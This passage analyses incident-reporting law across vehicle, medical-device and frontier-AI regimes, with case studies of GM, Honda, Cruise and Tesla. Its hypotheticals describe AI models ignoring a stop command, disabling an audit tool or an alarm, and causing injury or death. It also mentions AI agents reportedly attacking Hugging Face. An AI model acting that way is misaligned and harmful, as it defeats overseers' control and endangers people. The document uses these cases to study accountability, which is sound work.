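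These phrases refer to different kinds of knowledge. A company has actual knowledge when someone whose knowledge counts as the company's has grasped the relevant point. It has constructive knowledge when the law treats it as knowing something it should have concluded from the information it had, such as forty similar crash reports that nobody compared. Deliberate ignorance, also called wilful blindness, lies between the two. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who cancels a safety test because a bad result would be reportable may meet that description, but a company that never thought of running the test does not.

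In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court held that a manufacturer cannot escape its duty under the vehicle rule by declining to reach its own conclusion about safety. This reading is wider than the rule's word "determined", which seems to require actual knowledge. NHTSA has since relied on the decision, so in the agency's view the five days can start when the manufacturer should have reached that conclusion.

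### Whose knowledge counts

The law has to decide whose knowledge counts as a company's. For ordinary device reports, a manufacturer becomes aware of an event when any of its employees does, under the FDA definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart A*. If a sales representative hears over lunch that a pump has failed and injured a patient, the company's time to report may start then. The FDA also counts contractors and consultants who review and process complaints for the manufacturer, according to FDAnews' *Final Guidance Updates, Clarifies Medical Device Reporting Requirements*.

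A manufacturer has five working days to send the FDA its most urgent reports, which are required when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. For these reports, according to Mondaq's *New FDA Guidance on Medical Devices*, the only knowledge that counts is that of people who supervise regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job is to collect and report adverse events. A junior employee can recognise an injury but often cannot judge whether a whole product line needs fixing, which may become clear only from a trend across many complaints.

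Even under a detailed rule, organisations may look for ways to control when the reporting period starts. ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care*, guidance from a patient-safety organisation, describes how an outpatient facility can start its 10-day period either on the day its reporting manager receives an internal report or on the day it learns the results of an investigation. Waiting for the results avoids reports of doubtful cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the FDA's definition, under which a facility becomes aware when its medical personnel obtain information about a reportable event.

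SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code refer only to what the developer or signatory discovers, learns or becomes aware of, without specifying whose knowledge counts. American state courts would probably apply general agency law, which usually attributes to a company what its employees learn about matters within their jobs. Under that test, the knowledge of an engineer assigned to investigate a model's behaviour would count, but that of a recruiter who overheard the engineer probably would not. The knowledge of a contractor hired to review flagged conversations should also count, because the developer has delegated the job of noticing problems to the contractor.

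Sometimes no single employee knows all the relevant facts. One team may know that a model ignored a stop command, while another knows that a customer was hurt. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about a bank's failure to report large cash transactions, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to establish an intent to deceive this way.

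It is harder to say when a developer knows about something that only its monitoring software has detected. Suppose a monitor flags that a model has switched off an audit tool, and nobody opens the alert for a month. The developer could argue that it learned nothing until a person read the alert. A regulator could answer that the developer had the information all along, as a company does when it leaves a letter unopened. If unread alerts do not count, developers gain by not reading them. But counting every alert means that false alarms also start the clock, and a developer may have to review thousands of them within 72 hours. A law could avoid both problems by giving developers a fixed time to review alerts above a certain severity and starting the clock when that time ends. None of the three AI texts does this.

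### The General Motors ignition switch

The possible starting dates can be far apart, as they were in a case involving General Motors (GM). The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, steering and braking became harder, and the air bags could fail to inflate in a crash.

GM hired the law firm Jenner & Block to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. The firm's 2014 report, by Anton Valukas, showed that the evidence had passed through many people. An engineer approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. From 2004 other engineers received reports of stalling, but they treated stalling as a customer convenience issue, partly because they did not realise that the switch also disabled the air bags. In 2006 the first engineer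 approved a stiffer switch without giving it a new part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars could not see why the problem was concentrated in the older ones. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal crash connected the switch to the air bags, and a copy of his report reached GM's files. The change to the switch came to light only in 2013, after an expert working for a dead driver's family compared switches from different years.

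A GM committee decided on a recall on Friday 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on Friday 7 February. GM just met the deadline of five working days if the count began with the committee's decision, but NHTSA did not accept that start date. GM signed a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts penalties and continuing obligations without a trial. According to ABA Journal's *GM to pay record $35M civil penalty for delayed action*, GM admitted in the order that it had missed the deadline and agreed to give NHTSA full access to its internal investigation. Under NHTSA's *General Motors Consent Order* (2014), GM paid $35 million, the maximum for a related series of violations, and also owed $7,000 a day from 4 April 2014 until it gave the agency a written factual report.

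Just Auto reports that the recall, after two expansions, covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, and that GM had not told NHTSA about the defect during the agency's earlier reviews. GM already knew the rule. NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlement Amounts* shows that it had paid penalties for late recalls in 2001, 2002 and 2004, the largest of them $1 million over a wiper defect.

PBS's *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (2014) linked the switch to 13 deaths. It reported that GM had known of the problem for more than ten years, but also that GM had known as early as November 2009. Both statements can be true only if they refer to knowledge of different things, such as that the cars stalled and that the air bags were failing.

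The criminal settlement used yet another date for when GM knew of the defect. In September 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case. GM admitted that some of its staff had known by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the air bags, and that the company had not told NHTSA until February 2014. Prosecutors charged no individual employee and dropped the charges against GM in 2018 after it met the terms.

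GM therefore first knew of the defect sometime between 2004 and 2014, depending on the standard. Under a rule like the FDA's, the reporting period would probably have begun with the first reports of stalling, because a car that loses power in traffic is likely to injure someone eventually. NHTSA can at least investigate later when a manufacturer learned of a defect. Part 573 requires a manufacturer's defect report to include a chronology of the main events behind its decision, with the dates on which it received warranty claims and field reports. The incident forms in California and New York must include the date of the incident but need not include the date the developer discovered it. Without the discovery date, neither office can tell from the form whether the report was on time.

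### The deadlines

The table lists the main deadlines in each regime.

| Regime and report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, safety defect or breach of a standard | 5 working days | The defect "has been determined to be safety related", or the breach to exist |
| NHTSA, early warning data | 60 days | End of the quarter |
| FDA devices, manufacturer's ordinary report | 30 calendar days | Any employee becomes aware |
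| FDA devices, manufacturer's urgent report | 5 working days | Relevant managers or reporting staff become aware, or any employee if the FDA has asked for such reports |
| FDA devices, user facility | 10 working days | Medical personnel become aware |
| FDA drugs on the market, serious and unexpected event | 15 calendar days | The company receives the information |
| FDA drugs in trials, serious and unexpected reaction | 15 calendar days | The sponsor determines that the reaction qualifies |
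| FDA drugs in trials, fatal or life-threatening reaction | 7 calendar days | The sponsor receives the information |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses the risk |
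| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers' summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another permitted schedule | The calendar |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code, other serious harm | 15 days | The same |

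The AI Act requires providers that have not signed the Code to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days.

The rules for drug trials handle the start of the reporting period well. For most reactions, the 15 days begin once the sponsor decides that the case qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the FDA sets a shorter deadline and counts from when the sponsor receives the information, so the sponsor cannot delay the report by deliberating.

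Companies usually ask for more time. The truck maker International Harvester petitioned NHTSA in 1971 to change the five-day deadline, according to the agency's reply (Carter, *FMVSR Interpretation*, 1971), but the deadline is still five working days. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Governor Hochul first proposed replacing New York's 72-hour deadline with 15 days. The final text kept 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats as a marked departure from California's law.

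A law can set a short deadline and still get a full account by asking for less at first and more later. This answers the usual objection that early reports contain little and may be wrong. Under the EU Code, the first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, while the analysis of root causes can wait. The company then adds to its report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Device makers must send the FDA a supplement when they obtain required information that they lacked at first. In California and New York, a developer that learns more "may file an amended report" but does not have to, so the state office could receive a short description of an incident and never learn what caused it.

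The 24-hour duty is also narrow, because it applies only when a developer discovers that a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and the event must already fit one of the four categories. If thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital tomorrow, the theft does not fit, because nobody has yet been hurt. The developer would probably call the police anyway, but neither Act clearly requires it to.

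### One invented incident

Suppose a frontier model runs the refrigeration at a chain of warehouses. Assume that all three AI texts cover its developer, and that everyone agrees that the following events count as a loss of control.

- **Monday 1 March 2027.** The model ignores a stop command and reopens an ammonia valve. Two workers inhale the gas and go to hospital. The developer's monitoring software flags the ignored command, but nobody reads the alert.
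- **Wednesday 3 March.** The warehouse operator writes to a contractor who handles the developer's complaints. The message mentions both the ignored command and the injuries.
- **Monday 8 March.** An engineer reads the logs and tells her manager that the model probably caused the leak. She adds that the same version runs eleven other warehouses and may ignore commands there too.
- **Monday 15 March.** One of the workers dies.
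- **Monday 22 March.** The developer's safety committee concludes that a critical safety incident has occurred.

| If the clock starts with | RAISE Act | SB 53, and EU Code for injuries | EU Code for a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unread alert, 1 March | 4 March | 16 March | 11 March |
| The complaint, 3 March | 6 March | 18 March | 13 March |
| The engineer's finding, 8 March | 11 March | 23 March | 18 March |
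| The committee's conclusion, 22 March | 25 March | 6 April | 1 April |

In New York the report is due by 11 March at the latest, because the engineer's finding supports a reasonable belief. The state could argue that the complaint made it due by 6 March, but an unverified message may not be enough. The committee reaches its conclusion too late to affect the deadline. In California, the developer could claim that it discovered the incident only when the committee met. It could then report on 6 April, 36 days after the leak.

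The engineer's warning about the other warehouses probably reveals an imminent risk, so the developer must alert a suitable authority in both states, such as the fire service, by 9 March. That depends on her manager recognising both the risk and the incident.

Under the European Code, the 10 days run from awareness of the model's involvement, not from the worker's death. If the developer became aware on 8 March, it had three days left when the worker died. If the contractor's knowledge counts, the period ended two days before the death. The Code allows for "exceptional circumstances", and the AI Office would presumably accept a prompt report, but the drafters do not seem to have considered a delayed death.

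Under a rule like the FDA's, the contractor's knowledge would start a 30-day period on 3 March, and the report would be due on 2 April. Thirty days is a long time, but the developer would have much less room to argue about the date.

### The incentive not to look

A company that must report only what it knows can avoid reporting by knowing less. It can cut back its monitoring, cancel a worrying test or leave complaints with people who have no authority to act on them. The effect can be stated as a simple calculation. Suppose that looking costs *c* and has a probability *q* of turning up a reportable event. Finding the event early saves the company *h* in later repairs and lawsuits, and reporting it costs *R* in investigation and bad publicity. A company that cares only about money will look if

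*q*(*h* − *R*) > *c*.

If finding a problem early saves a company $20 million but reporting it costs $30 million, the company will not look for problems even when looking is free. Heavier fines for concealment do not solve this, because a company cannot conceal a problem it has not found. The fines make companies that have found a problem more likely to report it, but some companies that would otherwise have looked and kept quiet may decide not to look.

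The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described a related effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). When sellers may keep test results private, buyers suspect that a silent seller has bad results, so sellers test and disclose the good results. When the law requires sellers to disclose all their results, buyers can believe that a silent seller never tested, so some sellers stop testing.

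Companies do have other reasons to look for problems. Customers want reliable products, and a carmaker can be liable for a defective car whether or not it knew of the defect. These reasons are weaker for catastrophic risks from AI, because most of the harm would fall on strangers and might exceed what the developer could pay. Developers also cannot count on being the first to notice a problem. OpenAI, for example, identified its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face in July 2026 only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

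Treating a company as knowing what it should have recognised, known as constructive knowledge, removes part of the incentive not to look. If the company faces a fine *F* for an event it should have recognised, and *d* is the chance that the regulator learns of the event by another route, the condition for looking becomes *q*(*h* − *R* + *dF*) > *c*. In the example, the expected fine *dF* must exceed $10 million before the company gains by looking. New York's "reasonable belief" test treats companies as having constructive knowledge, and California's "discovering" might if courts read it broadly. The Code's reference to what a company suspects is closer to actual knowledge.

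But New York's test still requires the developer to have learned the facts. It would cover a company like GM, which had years of evidence and did not connect it, but not a developer that kept no logs. The FDA treats anything a manufacturer could find by testing a device or contacting the hospital as "reasonably known", but that provision governs only what a report must contain, and it applies only after the manufacturer has become aware of an event. If constructive knowledge extended to everything a company could have found, a company that feared being judged in hindsight would report almost everything, because one alert among thousands looks obvious after an accident.

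A direct duty to monitor applies even to a company that keeps no logs. The EU Code comes closest to imposing such a duty. Signatories agree to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to tell users and other companies how to report them. They must also monitor models on the market. The suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and checks on reasoning that the model does not show to users. Signatories must consider the listed methods but need not adopt each one. The drafters' justification is that by the time a company learns of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten. The AI Act also requires providers that have not signed the Code to "keep track of" serious incidents, but does not list methods.

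SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no general duty to monitor, but both require large developers to publish frameworks that describe in detail how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Both states can fine a large developer that does not follow its framework, so one that switches off monitoring it promised to run breaks the law even if no incident occurs. Medical device manufacturers already face a similar requirement. According to FDA guidance, they must keep written procedures for identifying and evaluating device events, along with complete complaint files, and an inspector can find that these are missing without knowing of any unreported injury.

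Under the American AI laws, however, developers largely choose what to promise in their frameworks. A promise of "appropriate monitoring" is very hard to break, unlike a commitment to review every serious alert within a day, so the rule may reward vague frameworks. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework at all. New York's office has broad rulemaking power and might be able to set minimum standards for how large developers look for incidents.

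## Late, missing and false reports

Concealment, in the strict sense, means knowingly withholding or falsifying information that a company has to report, though critics often use the word for any failure to tell a regulator about a danger. Companies also break reporting laws through bad software, misread rules and missed deadlines, and regulators can often fine them for this without proving that anyone meant to hide anything.

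### Five kinds of failure

Suppose an infusion pump injures a patient. The maker's report is late if it arrives after the deadline, and omitted if it never arrives. It is incomplete if the maker describes the injury but leaves out that the alarm did not sound, and false if the maker claims that it did. The maker may also report everything correctly but then refuse to tell the regulator how many other pumps have the same alarm.

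The table gives the main civil clause for each failure and the state of mind that the authority has to prove.

| Failure | NHTSA | FDA, devices | SB 53 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or omitted | Parts 573 and 579, with 49 U.S.C. 30165: none | Part 803: a significant or knowing departure from the rules, or else a risk to public health | Section 22757.13: none stated | Articles 55 and 101: intent or negligence |
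| Incomplete | Parts 573 and 579: none | Part 803: as for a late report | Section 22757.13, or 22757.12(e) if the gap makes a statement misleading: none stated | Articles 55 and 101: intent or negligence |
| False | Parts 573 and 579: none | 21 U.S.C. 331(q)(2): none stated | Section 22757.12(e): none, but with a good-faith exception | Articles 55, 91 and 101: intent or negligence |
| Refusal to answer | 49 U.S.C. 30166: none | Section 803.15: as for a late report | No specific clause | Articles 91 and 101: intent or negligence |

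US vehicle law has a separate civil penalty for companies that knowingly and wilfully submit materially false or misleading information, but only if they have certified that information as accurate. The FDA can withdraw a prescription drug's approval if the company fails to make the required reports. Neither New York's reporting clause, section 1422, nor California's requires a particular state of mind. Criminal charges often require proof of intent.

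A regulator that does not have to prove a state of mind may still have to prove when the company learned of the event, to show that a report was late. Intent can also affect the size of a fine. NHTSA, for example, considers what a manufacturer knew about its obligations.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2015) list of NHTSA's civil penalties for 2014 includes $3.5 million from Ferrari for failing to submit early warning reports. It also includes $441,000 from General Motors for missing the deadline to fully answer a special order, which is a set of questions that a company must answer. GM's payment equals 63 days at the $7,000 a day set in its ignition-switch settlement. The largest entry was Honda's.

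### Honda's missing reports

Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda reported 1,144 claims and notices of death or injury to NHTSA and left out 1,729, according to Honda's published Q&A (2014). NHTSA received about 40 percent of what it should have. Honda generally filed its quarterly reports on time, within 45 days of the end of the quarter when the rule allows 60, according to its *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014).

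Honda had asked an outside lawyer to find out what had gone wrong. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) traced 431 of the missing incidents mainly to two faults in how Honda moved records from its law department's database into its reports. The early warning rule covers written claims and notices but not purely oral ones, so the software picked out records with a date in the "written claim received" field. Staff often opened a record after a phone call and left that field blank. When a letter from the customer arrived later, nobody filled it in, because the people entering the data did not know that the software relied on it.

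The second fault was in the codes for types of complaint. Honda had hundreds of its own codes, which the software had to translate into about 20 NHTSA categories. The software could translate a specific code such as "lack of anti-lock brakes", but it dropped the record if an employee chose the general heading "brakes".

The other 1,298 incidents were missing because of how Honda read the rule, which requires manufacturers to report on a "notice received". Honda took this to exclude documents that its own staff had obtained. For example, if a customer phoned about a crash and a Honda investigator then collected the police report, Honda did not count that report as a notice. Honda later accepted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* that its interpretation had wrongly excluded some of these documents.

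Klein argued that the pattern of missing records pointed to error. The same blank fields appeared in complaints about pressure washers and outboard motors, which the rule does not cover. The missing vehicle incidents were spread across models roughly in line with sales and involved many different faults. If Honda had been hiding a particular defect, the missing incidents should have clustered around it.

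The air-bag cases also suggest that Honda was not trying to hide incidents from NHTSA. Eight of the unreported incidents involved ruptured air bags made by Takata, the supplier at the centre of a huge recall, according to *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths* (Nawaguna, 2015). But Klein found that Honda had already told NHTSA about the ruptures during the agency's air-bag investigation. One of them killed Ashley Parham in 2009. Honda gave NHTSA the details that September, then left her death out of its next early warning report because the date field was blank.

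Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, doubted the explanation, saying it "strains credulity" that a sophisticated company could make so many errors (Latin Post, *Honda Recall 2014*, 2014). Klein's firm already worked for Honda, which limits how independent his audit could be. Still, his account of the software is specific, and NHTSA could check it against Honda's records.

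Klein's evidence explains how the gaps arose better than it explains why they lasted. In 2011 a Honda employee noticed a problem with the date codes and thought it could have affected the reports, but apparently nobody followed up. In January 2012 NHTSA staff told Honda that several deaths and injuries on its list of Takata ruptures had no matching early warning reports. Honda promised to investigate and report back, but did not. That March a manager in its law department told staff to enter all new injury claims as written ones, backdated to 1 January. Honda also pulled just over 100 older files with no date and sent them to the office responsible for early warning reports. It did not tell NHTSA about the wider problem until October 2014.

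Little evidence from before 2011 suggests anything but error. The employee's suspicion that year is weak evidence of concealment, because it may never have reached anyone who could act on it. After NHTSA's calls in January 2012, Honda knew that some reports were probably missing, though not how many. The most important evidence comes from the review of the old files. Klein added the matters "determined to be reportable in 2012" to his list of unreported incidents, which implies that Honda's reviewers had identified reportable incidents that Honda still did not report. From about the spring of 2012, Honda's silence about those files looks like concealment.

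Klein suggests a more innocent explanation, which is that each person who knew more had to be done thought someone else was doing it. If so, Honda as a company had the knowledge and withheld the reports, but no individual decided to withhold them. That counts as concealment only if the law can combine the knowledge of several employees. Either way, "concealment" describes only a small part of the 1,729 incidents. Honda did not discover the fault in the complaint codes in 2012, and its reading of "notice received" was an open policy within the company, though a convenient one. Honda admitted only that it had "lacked the urgency needed to correct its problems on a timely basis".

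On 29 December 2014, less than two months after the special order, Honda signed the consent order and agreed to pay two penalties of $35 million each. The first was for deaths and injuries it had not reported. The second was for warranty claims it had left out since 2003, such as those on used cars it had certified and repairs it had paid for as goodwill. Honda also had to file the missing reports. The order makes no finding about intent, and NHTSA did not release Honda from any criminal liability.

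NHTSA had been slow too. Safety Research & Strategies' *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine* points out that NHTSA's staff had noticed the gap themselves, yet the agency imposed no penalty for almost three years, until the Takata air bags had become a national scandal. If NHTSA had insisted on the answer Honda promised in January 2012, it might have received the missing reports more than two years earlier.

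### The standing order on automated driving

Early warning reports are a poor way to monitor driving software because manufacturers file them only quarterly and do not have to identify which vehicles have automated driving. NHTSA therefore issued a standing general order in June 2021 that requires named companies to report individual crashes.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers "automated driving systems", which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. A crash on a public road counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

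A company must report a crash within five calendar days if anyone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For automated driving systems, it must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing. It must include less serious crashes involving these systems in monthly reports if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

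The reporting period starts when the company has notice, which NHTSA defines more broadly in this order than in the early warning rule. Information counts "in any form", whether it comes from the car, a news report or a phone call, even if the company has not verified it. This wording would have prevented Honda's dispute over written and oral notices. If the company lacks some of the required information, it must send what it has and state why the rest is missing. It must later update certain fields, including the narrative of the crash, if it learns something materially new. A single clause of the order provides for penalties if a company fails to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully".

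Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. Roach (2026), in *Supporting Statements Part A*, a filing for NHTSA, explains why the agency changed these rules. Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call at weekends and made errors more likely, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly notable crash.

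Those are sensible reasons for a longer deadline, but two other changes make omissions harder to detect. NHTSA no longer requires companies with nothing to report to send a monthly statement confirming this. Under the old rule, a company that left out a crash also had to make a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash separately, because the duplicates had caused confusion and had little investigative value, but they had let the agency notice when one company reported a crash and another did not.

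In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep its crash reporting order but criticised the new version for removing some crashes and not meaningfully addressing under-reporting. NHTSA removed, for example, Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but no other criterion applied. The order runs until April 2028.

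Companies can also get a report wrong without hiding anything. Under earlier versions of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, some companies classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

### Cruise's account of a crash

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

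Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the one-day deadline then in force. The report described the collision, but neither it nor the ten-day update mentioned that the taxi had dragged her. A reader would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. The dragging was the most important fact for judging Cruise's software, because a human driver had caused the first impact but the software had then moved the taxi again with her underneath.

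Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to show the regulators a video of the whole event but had connection problems in some meetings, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established a deliberate attempt to mislead them.

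The authorities treated the same omission differently. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise paid the state's Public Utilities Commission $112,500 for withholding information and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order with NHTSA, which treated its crash reports as incomplete. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and, in a deferred prosecution agreement, admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. NHTSA only had to show that the reports lacked required information, while the criminal case also depended on what Cruise knew and intended.

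Neither the longer deadline now in force nor the duty to update a report would have solved this problem. Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed anything, and the duty to update applies when a company receives new information. For errors in a report already filed, the order's wording is softer, and the company "should" contact NHTSA as soon as possible. The problem arose even though Cruise talked to regulators the day after the crash, so the agency's confidence that companies will call about notable crashes is also less reassuring.

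### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla, a check on whether a company is meeting its legal duties, after finding numerous crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It had sent many of the reports in a single batch. Tesla told NHTSA that a data collection problem had caused the delay and that it had since fixed the problem.

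A long gap between a crash and a report does not prove that the report was late, because the deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. If a car failed to transmit its data and nobody else told Tesla about the crash, the deadline had not started to run. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to sort them, Tesla probably had notice, since the order's definition of notice includes information from vehicles in any form. Tesla's explanation could describe either situation. NHTSA began by looking into late reports, but it also set out to learn whether other reports were still missing and whether those it had received were complete.

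It is unclear whether the inquiry is still open. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a review of the agency's work published that November, mentions no finding or penalty against Tesla, but this is only weak evidence that there has been none.

### False statements about AI

California's SB 53 bans certain false statements as well as requiring developers to report incidents. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their published frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The legislature added this exception to answer opponents of the bill, according to the Assembly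 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Both parts of the exception must be met, so a sincere statement must also be reasonable. Suppose a company's security team is investigating a break-in, and the chief executive, without asking the team, announces that nobody has gained access to the model weights. She may believe it, but a court could find it unreasonable to say so without checking. The state would not have to prove that she knew the statement was false. SB 53 is therefore stricter than a ban on deliberate lies, but more lenient than the rules that NHTSA used against Honda, under which even an honest, reasonable error can lead to a fine.

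The exception applies only to statements. It covers an honest and reasonable mistake in a report, but not a failure to report, even one caused by a good-faith misreading of the definition of a critical safety incident. This gives developers a reason to report doubtful cases.

The ban's subject matter is a more serious limit. Suppose a developer reports that its model switched off a ventilator and injured one patient, but leaves out that the model had first disabled the alarm, an omission much like Cruise's. The developer could argue that the ban does not apply because one injury has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General could reply that a model disabling safety equipment is relevant to catastrophic risk, or that a report missing so much does not meet the Act's reporting requirement. However, California's form requires only a "short and plain statement" of what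 happened, and the developer could claim it provided one.

New York's Attorney General can also sue large developers over false statements. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited only knowingly false statements, but the amended Act largely follows California's approach.

SB 53 does not specifically require a developer to answer follow-up questions from the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can use general powers to subpoena information, but the Office may need to ask a simple question long before anyone is ready to start a legal investigation. New York's office could probably use its rulemaking power to require answers.

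The EU AI Act covers follow-up questions in Article 91, which lets the European Commission request documents and information from a provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The provider is still responsible for answers its lawyers send on its behalf. Article 99 sets a similar rule for answers to national authorities, mainly for companies with duties under other parts of the Act.

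These clauses apply to answers, not to reports a company sends without a request. To fine a provider for a false or incomplete incident report, the Commission would have to rely on the duty in Article 55 to report relevant information about serious incidents. It could also send the provider a formal request about the same incident, and the provider would then have to correct its account or risk a fine for repeating it.

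## When failing to report is a crime

NHTSA's penalties against GM and Honda were civil, so the companies paid and nobody risked prison. US law also treats some failures to report as crimes. Prosecutors bring few such cases because they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and usually must show what a particular person knew or intended.

### The TREAD Act offence

The TREAD Act added a criminal provision to US vehicle law, section 30170 of title 49. It does not punish a missing report as such. Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties*, a prosecutor must prove that:

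- a person violated section 1001 of title 18, the general federal law on false statements, in connection with the reporting requirements of section 30166
- the person specifically intended to mislead the Secretary of Transportation about a safety defect
- the defect has caused death or serious bodily injury

The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, a fine or both.

Section 1001 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to the federal government, use a false document or conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The usual maximum prison sentence is five years. A fact is material if it could influence what the government does, even if it had no effect. Courts generally treat silence as concealment only when the person had a legal duty to speak, and NHTSA's reporting rules create that duty.

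The other two elements make the TREAD Act offence much narrower than section 1001. The offence does not apply if an engineer falsifies an early warning report to hide a brake defect that has not yet hurt anyone. It also does not apply if the defect has only broken someone's arm, because "serious bodily injury" means an injury that involves, for example, a substantial risk of death, extreme pain or the lasting loss of a limb's use.

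Because the offence refers to section 30166, it may not cover the most important report, the notice to NHTSA of a defect. Section 30118 imposes that duty, while section 30166 covers early warning data and answers to NHTSA's questions. Steinzor (2015), in *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"*, argues that prosecutors could have used the offence against GM staff who failed to report the ignition-switch defect. Such a prosecution might have succeeded, since NHTSA issued its defect-notice rule partly under section 30166, but a defendant could reasonably have argued that the offence did not apply.

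Congress also included a safe harbour that protects people who correct a report in time, provided they did not know that the violation would result in an accident causing death or serious injury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil and Criminal Penalties* allows 30 calendar days from the date of the false report or the day a missing one was due. Within that time, NHTSA must receive a signed document that identifies each improper or missing report and supplies the correct information.

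While the bill was pending, the consumer group Public Citizen objected that this clause would give immunity to people who had knowingly lied about safety. But NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) reported that the agency had received no submissions since it issued the rule in December 2000. In May 2026 NHTSA nevertheless asked to extend the filing procedure.

The safe harbour's terms help to explain this. A company that discovers its errors years later, as Honda did, is far too late to qualify. The safe harbour also protects people only from the penalties in section 30170, so someone who signs a document admitting to a false report could still face five years in prison under section 1001.

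There is no known prosecution under section 30170 itself. Brookins (2017), in *A Responsible Approach to Safety Regulation in the Automobile Industry*, refers to criminal cases brought under the TREAD Act, but his example is GM's settlement, which rested on other laws. Prosecutors have little reason to use section 30170 because it requires proof of an injury and a request from the Secretary of Transportation, while they can charge a false statement under section 1001 without either. The only advantage of section 30170 is a longer prison term, which matters only in cases against individuals, whose intent is hardest to prove.

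Congress has written simpler offences for other industries. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting and recordkeeping violations*, an airline, or any of its officers or employees, commits a crime by intentionally failing to make a required report. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the defendant intended to mislead, but the penalty for a missing report is only a fine.

### Toyota and Takata

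Federal prosecutors have mostly charged car companies with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. The crime carries up to 20 years in prison, and the government can seek forfeiture of the proceeds.

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution on a single charge of wire fraud. After a Lexus crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009, Toyota had recalled several models whose floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. It assured the public that it had addressed the root cause, although its own tests showed that some models it had not recalled were just as susceptible. Toyota also knew that another type of pedal could stick. It had begun to change the design for American cars, then cancelled the change and told staff not to put anything about the cancellation in writing,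 so that NHTSA would not find out.

Toyota's admissions did not cover the electronic throttle, which some experts blamed for sudden acceleration. Steinzor notes that NASA's engineers examined Toyota's computer systems for months and found no fault. The court dismissed the charge in 2017, after Toyota complied with the agreement.

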